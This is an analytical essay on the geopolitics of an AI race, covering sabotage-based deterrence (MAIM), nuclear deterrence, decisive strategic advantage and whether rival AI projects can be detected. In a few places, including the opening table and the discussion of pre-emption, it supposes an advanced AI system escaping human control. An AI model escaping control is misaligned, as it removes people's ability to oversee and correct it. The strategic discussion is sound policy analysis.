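| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit back | Fails: AI could imitate another country's methods |
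| A response that survives the first blow | Very likely | Uncertain: nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could destroy |
| A response that works | Very likely | Uncertain: the leader could rebuild, or train its models elsewhere |
| Control over the weapons | Warheads do not launch themselves | Uncertain: an AI system might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of this | Fails: governments do not yet think in these terms |

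Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that this comparison misreads the proposal. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, with the trailing state attacking a project before it becomes dangerous. The trailing state therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and it does not need to identify an attacker because it is responding to a project. The leader also does not need to know who is sabotaging its training runs to conclude that the next run would probably fail too.

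This removes the third and fourth conditions, which concern retaliation. The original paper contributed to the misunderstanding by modelling the name on MAD and calling the rivals' response retaliatory in its conclusion. If the purpose is pre-emption, the possible loss of control over an AI system gives rivals a further reason to intervene. But a trailing state that wants to strike first still has to recognise a dangerous project, decide when to act and succeed, so the objections about red lines, visibility and effectiveness remain.

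Hendrycks and Khoja also respond on red lines, saying that an intelligence recursion would be a clear reason to intervene and that, according to most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks it could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to react.

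Hendrycks and Khoja add that red lines need not be exact. Their example is that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never defined exactly what would provoke a military response. This supports them only in part, because other states may have had little to gain from blacking out American cities. A blackout is also obvious, whereas a company could hand over its research to AI systems one task at a time, and its own staff might disagree about when the recursion had begun.

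### Is losing the project enough of a punishment?

As a deterrent, pre-emption has a weakness that retaliation does not. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a leader which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. If so, the threat of pre-emption gives the leader little reason to stop.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how large the difference is. It concerns a state that is thinking of striking first against a nuclear-armed rival. Let V be the value of a successful strike, π the probability of success, I the cost of trying, and D the damage if the rival survives and hits back. The strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than:

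(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If the attempt itself loses the attacker 10 units, retaliation after a failed strike would do 200 units of damage and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 220. The same formula can describe a leader considering a bid for dominance, with π as the probability that its project survives sabotage. If the leader can lose only the project, D is 0, and at even odds a prize of just over 20 makes the bid worthwhile. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter the leader as strongly as the nuclear threat does.

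The numbers are invented, but a threat that only takes away what the leader hoped to gain must be much more reliable than one that also punishes the leader. The risk that sabotage will lead to a wider war adds some punishment, though the trailing state would suffer from that war too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a leader which succeeds will dominate its rivals so completely that they cannot hit back. If so, the trailing state's only chance is to act before the leader succeeds, even if its threats deter poorly.

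Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some leaders might race despite the threat. They think MAIM would still be useful, because a determined leader would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. The leader might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and if it refused every offer to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying MAIM prevents a bid for dominance, but any delay helps a trailing state that can use the time to catch up.

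The leader might also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

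Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will come to see the pursuit of superintelligence as a threat in itself, and sabotage as self-defence. This change might help a trailing state justify an attack, but it would not protect that state from retaliation. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But MAIM requires a weaker state to attack a stronger one, and the United States was much stronger than Iran.

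Hendrycks and Khoja's essay appears to be the latest full restatement of the case by the proposal's supporters, and Khoja thinks it perhaps argues the case better than the original paper did. The debate has not moved far since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still refers readers to the 2025 paper and to the criticisms from that spring.

### A veto for as long as the race lasts

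If MAIM works, it gives the trailing state a veto over the leader's bid for dominance. In the bargaining example, this veto could be worth more than an ordinary threat to do damage. Without a deal, the leader expected 80 units and the trailing state 5, because the leader would go on to dominate. Suppose a successful veto would instead keep both states roughly where they are today, at 30 and 20, and a deal to develop superintelligence together would still be worth 100. Nash's solution would then give the leader 55 and the trailing state 45. The earlier sabotage threat, which hurt the leader without protecting the trailing state, gained it only 30.

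An unreliable veto is worth much less. If the attack had a one in four chance of stopping the leader, and failure left both states as they would have been without it, the trailing state's share in a deal would be about 21. Attacking would raise what it could expect without a deal from 5 to 8.75. Unlike in the earlier example, it would therefore have a reason to carry out its threat, but only if its losses from the attack and the leader's response totalled less than 3.75. A leader that could convincingly threaten greater losses could cancel the veto without hardening its data centres.

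Secrecy makes sabotage safer but harder to use in bargaining. A trailing state can delay the leader anonymously, but to get concessions in exchange for restraint, it must let the leader know, at least in private, that it is responsible for the attacks. It then loses some of its protection against retaliation.

The leader can also sabotage the trailing state's projects, and *Against racing to AGI* describes the result as a slowdown on both sides. Delaney expects that the United States would respond much more harshly if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. A trailing state would therefore probably have to give up its own bid for dominance to stop the leader's. Russia would have little to give up, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A deal between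 the United States and China would thus not be enough if Russia could still sabotage the project and got nothing for holding back.

A veto by itself only stops the leader from keeping for itself all the income and territory in space that superintelligence might bring. To get a share, the trailing state has to trade its veto for one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that once the risks were better understood, states could allow an intelligence recursion under joint supervision, after negotiating how to share the benefits. The trailing state would have to settle its share before the recursion began, because a leader that gained a large enough advantage from it would no longer need to fear sabotage.

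## The view that nuclear weapons guarantee the loser a minimum

A trailing state that failed to sabotage the leader's project in time might still have nuclear weapons. Even a country with no AI industry could destroy a conqueror's cities if enough of its missiles survived and got through. The argument for a guaranteed minimum assumes that such retaliation stays possible, but Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could make it impossible.

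### Why conquest would cost too much

The argument comes from Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, two American political scientists who wrote during the Cold War. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes two ways to discourage an attack. Defence makes the attack hard to carry out, as a fortress does. Deterrence threatens a punishment that outweighs the attacker's gains, even if it does nothing to stop the attack itself. A state that relies on deterrence only has to be able to hit back, so it doesn't need to keep up with its enemy's army as it would if it relied on defence.

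A technological lag therefore matters less than it would in an ordinary war. Waltz's example of a lag that did matter is the Dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906 whose guns made older battleships obsolete. Missiles don't fight other missiles, so an old one can still destroy a city after the enemy has built better ones. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence.

The number of missiles also matters less than one might expect, since a government that fears losing two cities will hold back almost as firmly as one that fears losing ten. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021) explains that Jervis and others similarly thought a small nuclear force does the same job as a large one once both sides have a second-strike capability. Waltz applied this to conventional forces as well, arguing that if nobody dares use a large army against a nuclear power, a small army is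 as good as a large one. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes this passage in order to dispute it. By Waltz's reasoning, an army of AI-controlled drones would be no more use for conquering Russia than tanks are now.

Waltz adds that a state defending its own territory usually cares more about the outcome than a state trying to annex it, and both sides know this. Jervis drew on the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. He expected crises between the superpowers to be rare and the status quo to be fairly easy to maintain, according to a summary quoted in *Variable MADness*.

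Governments have not behaved as if they fully believed Jervis's theory. The United States kept seeking nuclear superiority late in the Cold War. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that explain why nuclear-armed states still compete so hard, but finds that the fear of a war getting out of hand restrains them. China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026), but it is adding more and has built three new fields of missile silos. It would probably not spend this money if it were sure that a small force was enough. But the guarantee of a minimum needs only part of Jervis's theory. It can hold even while states compete, as long as none of them thinks it can conquer a nuclear power without unacceptable losses.

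### What the minimum leaves out

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or weapons than on which side is willing to run the greater risk. Nuclear weapons therefore limit how far others can coerce a state over what it cares about most, such as its territory and the survival of its regime. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives Washington only limited influence over Moscow.

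The same reasoning works against a trailing state that wants more than it has. If a state fights hardest to keep what it has, the leader would be more determined than its rival in a dispute over the leader's own factories or AI models.

Space is a less clear case because no state owns it. A trailing state could claim, perhaps rightly, that it was only deterring the leader from taking what belongs to everyone, and that permanent exclusion would threaten its survival. But the leader would take the solar system gradually, and no single mine or power station would seem worth a nuclear war. By the time the trailing state was alarmed enough to act, it would have to force the leader out.

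Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on a state's own territory either. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both sides deliberately kept the fighting conventional. The Swedish institute SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, four of which involved at least one nuclear power. Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities that year, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at their bases. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. A state that led the AI race and had superior drones and cyberweapons would have many more ways to hurt a nuclear-armed rival without invading it.

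### North Korea: a secure state with little income

North Korea shows what a poor state can get from nuclear weapons. South Korea's central bank put the North's 2025 national income at about $34 billion, 1.8% of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). Income per person was 3.6% of the South's. Such estimates are uncertain because the regime is so secretive, according to KEI's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap.

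North Korea's arsenal has grown much faster than its economy. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90. The estimate was 50 warheads a year earlier and 30 in 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026).

No state has invaded North Korea since the Korean War, although the United States and South Korea have much stronger conventional forces. Nuclear weapons can't be the only reason, because nobody invaded in the decades before its first nuclear test in 2006 either. North Korea could already shell Seoul, and it had an alliance with China. Still, governments without nuclear weapons have fared worse. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that same year, and its government fell in 2011 after NATO bombed its forces.

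North Korea has got much less from negotiating over its weapons:

| Talks | Its nuclear programme at the time | What it offered | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and no tests | To freeze plutonium production | 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the deal collapsed, and a promise of two power reactors that nobody finished |
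| Six-Party Talks, 2007 | One small test | To shut down and disable its main reactor | More fuel oil, the release of about $25 million in frozen funds, and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| Hanoi summit, 2019 | Six tests, and missiles that could probably reach the United States | To dismantle its main nuclear complex in return for relief from most sanctions | No agreement |

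North Korea's gains shrank as its arsenal grew. Three negotiations under different presidents can't show that one caused the other, but they don't support the idea that a stronger arsenal brings in more income. In 1994 the United States was paying North Korea not to build a bomb. By 2019 the United States had coexisted with a nuclear-armed North Korea for over a decade, and the offer would have left most of the existing weapons in place.

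South Korea's wealth is the closest equivalent here to a leader's gains from AI. One per cent of the South's national income would raise the North's by more than half, but the North has never secured such a payment, even though it could do terrible damage to Seoul. The South did send food and fertiliser for some years in the hope of better relations. It also ran a joint factory park at Kaesong, just inside the North, but shut it in 2016 after the North's fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch, so the weapons programme cost the North that income. The United Nations sanctions are still in force.

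North Korea's economy has grown by more than 3% a year since 2023. The Korea Times attributes this partly to trade with China and to closer ties with Russia, to which North Korea has sent weapons and about 15,000 combat troops. The arms sales break UN sanctions (NK Insider, *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*, 2026). North Korea earned money from Russia because Russia needed shells and soldiers. If the winner of an AI race had machines that could make the shells and do the fighting, it might have no reason to buy anything from the losers.

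North Korea is an extreme case. Its own economic policies explain much of its poverty, and China or Russia would have far more to offer in a bargain.

### Goldstein and Salib on losing the AGI race

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because governments that fear losing their deterrent will take great risks to keep it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that superintelligence would not give a decisive military advantage if deterrence still worked.

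Under the first possibility, Goldstein and Salib think the loser keeps its homeland but not its influence abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. If China won the AGI race, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner could start many more wars in third countries and expect to win them, without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. Smaller states would then suffer much of the harm from the great powers' stalemate.

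Under the second possibility, a government might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by blowing up a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which missile defences could not stop. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A state that tried to preserve its deterrent this way could therefore lose the security it had provided.

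Goldstein and Salib are mainly concerned with military power, but an AGI race could also open a huge economic gap. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leader will gain a decisive economic as well as military advantage. Researchers at RAND describe how an early lead could become permanent if the leader keeps reinvesting what it gains from AI in better AI. On Waltz's reasoning, this gap would not by itself make conquest any safer, because a richer country's cities are just as vulnerable to nuclear attack and it has more to lose. The trailing state would be in danger if the leader spent its new wealth on missile defences and on ways to find submarines.

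### Trailing states without nuclear weapons

The American promise to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea protects them less well than their own nuclear weapons would, because the United States would have to risk its own cities to defend theirs. According to Waltz, West Europeans began to doubt America's promise to defend them once the Soviet Union could strike American cities. These doubts helped persuade Britain to keep its nuclear force and France to build one. The alliance still survived, partly because its weaker members had no better protector.

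An AI lead for China would further strain the American promise to defend its allies. The United States can now hope to defend Japan with conventional forces. If Chinese AI made those forces far too weak to do so, Washington would have to choose much sooner between nuclear war and abandoning its ally. If the United States won the race instead, the promise might become more reliable, but its allies would find it hard to refuse what Washington asked in return.

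Some of America's allies are already strengthening their nuclear arrangements. Kristensen and Korda report that Britain plans to buy 12 aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing scheme, under which allied pilots would drop American bombs in a war. France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035. Sharing may make the American promise more convincing, but the United States keeps control of the bombs, so its allies can't retaliate with them without its consent.

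An AI gap would give these countries more reason to want their own nuclear weapons. Two of the seven motives Waltz lists fit the situation closely, namely fear of an adversary's conventional strength and the hope of avoiding a ruinously expensive arms race. A country that could not afford enough chips for a modern army might well afford some warheads. It would gain little from pooling a small arsenal with its neighbours' because, as Waltz observes, no government wants another to make a decision that could destroy its country.

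A state without nuclear weapons may struggle to build them in time. Waltz stresses that a nuclear programme takes years, and powerful states can interrupt it. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops, then gave it up under American pressure. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites although Iran had not built a weapon. A state with much better AI would probably discover such a programme earlier. A country that expected to fall far behind in AI would therefore do best to start before that happened. Japan, which already holds tonnes of plutonium, could move faster than most, while Brazil and Indonesia would have much more left to do.

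### A secure floor can still be a low one

In the earlier example, a deal was worth 100 units, and without one the leader expected 80 and the trailing state 5. Suppose the trailing state would produce its 5 units on its own territory. If it had no deterrent, the leader might seize that territory and end up with 83 units after the costs of occupation, which would lower the trailing state's bargaining floor from 5 units to zero. Nash's solution would then give the trailing state 8.5 units, compared with 12.5 if it had a deterrent.

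The trailing state is guaranteed only 5 of those 12.5 units, and the other 7.5 depend on a deal with the leader. If the leader needed nothing from the trailing state and lost nothing by ignoring it, there would be no savings to share, and the trailing state would get only the 5.

The floor also shrinks as a share of the whole when the leader grows. Without a deal, the trailing state has 5 units and the leader has 80, so the trailing state's share is about 6%. If the leader's 80 units became 800, that share would fall to 0.6%, even though the trailing state would be no poorer. Keeping 5 units could still mean that the people who live there keep their country, but it could be close to nothing as a share of the long-term future. A state that held a tenth of the Earth would receive about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's energy.

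A trailing state could try to get more than the minimum by threatening to use its nuclear weapons for something other than self-defence. This would work only if the leading state believed the threat, and scholars disagree about what past nuclear threats show.

The leader might also pay a rival a lot to disarm, even without being threatened. As long as the rival's arsenal exists, an accident or a misread warning could destroy some of the leader's cities, and the leader would have more to lose as it grew richer. But by disarming, the trailing state would give up the weapons that guaranteed its minimum, and it would then have no way to make the leader keep paying.

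## The view that a dominant leader can set the losers' threats aside

Sabotage and nuclear retaliation give the losing states bargaining power only because they could hurt the leader. On the third view, that potential harm shrinks as the leader pulls ahead, until the leader no longer has to make concessions to avoid it. The leader could reach that point by destroying its rivals' missiles, or by leaving them in place and ensuring that they could do little damage.

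### Two levels of dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. He meant technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". Domination is harder to achieve than the power to destroy. The United States and Russia could each destroy the other, but neither dominates the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that a dominant state might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the state be able to get its way indefinitely across all levers of power.

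A strategic monopoly, which ends the nuclear balance, is the only one of Hendrycks and colleagues' two levels that meets Bostrom's definition. Subnuclear dominance leaves that balance intact, but a leader that had it might still get most of what it wanted if it never gave its rivals a good reason to use their nuclear weapons.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and he thinks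 it would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a conflict between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. The leader might find the weaker side's submarines. It might also take over through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense, even if all the weaker side's missiles still worked.

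### Growing until the rival's share is negligible

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The essay, which calls its conclusions tentative, notes that economies today can't simply build more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so a large economy would grow faster than a small one.

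Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other have 60% and 40% of world output, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger bloc starts out growing at 3.3% a year and the smaller at 2.2%. The larger bloc has 67% of the total after 15 years, 86% after 27 years and 98% after 29.7 years. Output under this equation becomes infinite in year 30, so the equation must stop holding before then. The smaller bloc's share falls to 2% even though its output nearly triples and no one takes anything from it.

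The leader would need more than half of world output to do this, or the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made the first industrial countries pull away from the rest.

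A trailing state could threaten to stop trading, since no country makes everything it needs and computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. This would be terrible for everyone, but the leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon make up the loss. The threat would therefore be weak once growth was that fast.

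The lead might still be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of new technology to invent and the others would catch up. The leader could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output. Its rivals could then copy every machine it had and still have few resources to use them on. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

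Winter-Levy, the Carnegie researcher, told 80,000 Hours that wealth gives a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can't make it do much against its will. He adds that the United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still lost. These are good reasons to doubt that a rich leader could govern its rivals. But a leader that outgrows its rivals doesn't need their obedience, and North Korea's weapons have not brought it a share of South Korea's income.

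### Other ways around a working arsenal

A leader could also spread out and protect what it owns. If its 80 units of wealth were divided evenly among eight places, a rival able to destroy four of them could threaten 40 units. If the same wealth were divided among 80 places, the same attack would destroy only 4 units. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can already move training to other sites and may come to depend less on any single location. A population is much harder to spread out. Factories can go underground or into orbit, but most of the leader's citizens would still live in cities, so these measures work better against sabotage than against nuclear weapons.

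A leader could also win over the people a rival depends on. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed that democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. If a trailing state's trading partners accepted such an offer, the state would lose suppliers and markets and have fewer allies to join it in a threat. The leader might try to persuade or bribe the rival's own elites too. Amodei mentions influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, whose refusal to launch would undermine deterrence.

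The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas is a common example in this debate. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader presented it as a few hundred men defeating millions. Others answered that disease helped the Spanish, and that many local people joined them because they wrongly expected to do well afterwards. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an advanced AI could recruit local factions too. If so, a leader might no longer need the small states that had helped it defeat its main rival.

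But buying support conflicts with outgrowing everyone. The White House wants to establish global dominance through technology exports, but exports also give other countries machines to take apart and copy. Forethought thinks that a leader determined to outgrow the world would have to block many of these exports, even though its own companies would lose money. If the leader were the United States, many Americans would also dislike shutting other democracies out of trade.

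The leader might also act faster than its rivals can decide how to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that faster military AI would leave governments less time to think in a crisis. A leader could, for example, disable a rival's air defences and offer terms before the rival's cabinet had agreed on what was happening. A rival that feared this might let an AI system decide when to launch its missiles. That would restore its threat to retaliate but make accidental war more likely.

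### Hardening, hiding and threatening to hit back

Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM is for the leader to harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for sabotage. This would suit a state that expected to become dominant. Concealment leaves a rival unsure where to strike and how far the project has got, and the threat of retaliation gives it a reason not to attack even if it could succeed. The appeal for the United States is that this policy keeps open the chance of a decisive victory, whereas accepting MAIM would preserve the present balance of power.

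Hardening makes the leader's threat to retaliate easier to believe. In the earlier example, an attack with a one in four chance of stopping the leader was worth 3.75 units to the trailing state, so the leader had to threaten more damage than that. If hardening cuts the chance to one in ten, the attack is worth only 1.5 units. The leader can then deter it by threatening a much milder response, such as an embargo or a cyberattack, which it would be more willing to carry out than a nuclear strike.

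Concealment is harder to defend. A rival that can't see what the leader is building may assume the worst and attack early, so the policy is most dangerous in the years before it has succeeded. Such a rival fears what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls *trampling*, in which the leader uses its dominance to threaten the rival's very survival. A government that expected this might accept the risk of nuclear war to prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* likewise finds preventive war most plausible when the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate, and a leader that hides its projects makes any such promise harder to check.

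### How abrupt could a lead be?

The dominance view requires the leader to get far ahead before its rivals can react. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this will happen, because AI improved at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025 while China stayed about six months behind. But no company has handed all of its AI research to AI systems, so this record can't show how an intelligence recursion would affect the gap.

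Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from leading in AI to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. At ten times the normal pace of research, a six-month lead is worth only five years of progress. Aschenbrenner says a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough, partly because superhuman hacking might disable older militaries without any new factories. But for six months to be worth even 20 years, research would have to run at about 40 times the normal pace. At ten times the pace, the lead would have to be about two years.

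The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in the reading group. He agreed that a very fast change could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The need to build machines and factories would probably slow the leader down further. Forethought estimates that the stock of both would double about once a year after AGI. If two countries have equal economies and one starts growing at this rate six months before the other, the early starter ends up 41% larger, with 59% of their combined output. That is a clear lead but not dominance. With monthly doubling, the same head start would make it 64 times larger. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. In a later note in the essay, it treats very fast growth as more plausible than it did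 in the original estimate, if AI has first greatly improved its own software. How much a lead matters therefore depends on how fast the leader's industry can grow.

Theft could close the gap too. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could steal an automated AI researcher from an American company and start its own recursion, perhaps moving faster because it was less cautious. But a copied model still needs chips, and with a sixteenth of America's computing power, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. Theft may also get harder once a recursion is under way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would stop when AI systems did all the sensitive work, because no human insiders would be left to recruit. A trailing state's best chance to steal the model would then come before the leader's research was fully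 automated.

Winter-Levy also expects the leader's armed forces to need time to test a new capability and change their plans, even if the technology arrives overnight. He makes an exception for AI that finds more in the intelligence a state already collects, since rivals might never notice the improvement. They would be more likely to notice millions of underwater sensors or thousands of new interceptors in time to respond.

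Today's lead is therefore too short for dominance if industry doubles once a year and research speeds up tenfold. The view is much more convincing for a leader that stays several years ahead, or whose economy doubles within weeks.

### Which threats would lose their value first

In bargaining terms, a leader approaching dominance first reduces the harm that its rivals could do, and then its own need for a deal. The example of a deal worth 100 units shows what this does to the trailing state's share under Nash's solution:

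| Situation | Leader without a deal | Trailing state without a deal | Trailing state's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage would cost the leader 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Sabotage would cost the leader only 10 | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| The trailing state makes no threat | 80 | 5 | 12.5 |
| The leader loses nothing by refusing a deal | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| The leader can also seize the rival's territory at no cost | 100 | 0 | 0 |

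The threat of sabotage becomes worthless before the leader is completely safe. Once the leader would lose no more from an attack than the 5 units the trailing state would lose, the trailing state gains nothing by threatening one. A leader with subnuclear dominance could push its rival down to the fourth row, but it would need a strategic monopoly to push it to the last row, because nuclear weapons protect the remaining 5 units.

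Covert sabotage would probably be the first threat to stop working. The leader's AI would be better at finding weaknesses in the leader's own systems, and once the leader had copies of a finished model in many places, ruining the next training run would no longer take away its advantage. Missile strikes on data centres would work for somewhat longer, until the leader had spread out or buried its computers.

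The power to withhold chip-making machines and other supplies would last until the leader could make them itself, which depends on how fast its industry grows. The threat of debris in orbit might even become stronger for a while, since a leader starting to build in space would have more to lose there. It would fade once most of the leader's space industry was far from Earth.

Nuclear retaliation would probably be the last threat a trailing state lost. The state doesn't need the latest technology to keep some missiles hidden, and the leader would have to stop almost all of them. But if the leader could win over or deceive the people who control the missiles, the trailing state might lose this last protection while still having its missiles.

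## Can a rival's AI project be seen and stopped in time?

To bargain with the threat of sabotage, a trailing state has to be able to carry it out. It must find the leader's project, recognise when the project becomes dangerous, and set it back for long enough to matter. Suppose it has an 80% chance of finding the project, a 60% chance of recognising the danger in time and a 50% chance of doing enough damage. It would then succeed 24% of the time, close to the one in four chance that raised its share of a 100-unit deal from 12.5 to about 21 in the earlier example. These percentages are invented, but there is some real evidence on each step.

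### Finding the project

Data centres for frontier AI are hard to hide. They draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity at fixed, known addresses, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. One site that Amazon runs for Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized power station produces. The article covers *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), an American study that compares data centres to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It maps the resources that a rival could try to deny a country, such as chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The study contains no numerical simulation, so it can't show how long any of these attacks would delay the leader.

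A state can know where a rival's data centres are without knowing what the computers in them are doing. Arnold, the political scientist who raised the observability problem in AI Frontiers, thinks the MAIM proposal relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, none of which show up in satellite photographs. His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than American companies were using, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI closely for years.

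There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites. He expects China to find monitoring easier, because Western companies have lax security and open societies are easier to spy on. That would help the trailing state if the United States stays ahead. The United States would find Chinese companies harder to watch, although many of them publish their models.

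Either side can also mislead the other. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will hide both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI. It also predicts that China will gather its chips into very large clusters, which would give American satellites fewer and bigger buildings to look for.

Arnold worries that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service that happened to need a lot of chips. False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose a state watches 20 projects, one of them dangerous, and has a 90% chance of detecting the dangerous one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one. On average it would get 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

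Better spying would reduce these errors, but an agent who can tell how close a company is to superintelligence can probably also steal what the company knows. The leading state would therefore treat any close observation as theft, even if the trailing state only wanted a warning.

### Recognising the dangerous moment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the main weakness of deterrence by sabotage is the lack of a red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern such a line. The state being deterred must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see when it crosses, and they must be able to communicate clearly where the line is.

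Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react, because the step from AI that writes software under supervision to AI that does all the research may be very short. Companies are also taking that step gradually, so a government would struggle to justify an attack at any one point.

Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is also difficult, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended this. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to get more out of a model after training it. A foreign intelligence service will know even less about a model's abilities than its developer does.

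Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular. The trailing state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can get them only if the leader already takes that threat seriously. It could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the project, though this would look much more like blackmail.

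Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months to years, long enough for rivals to disrupt it. If a recursion proved too late a warning, they think states could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines.

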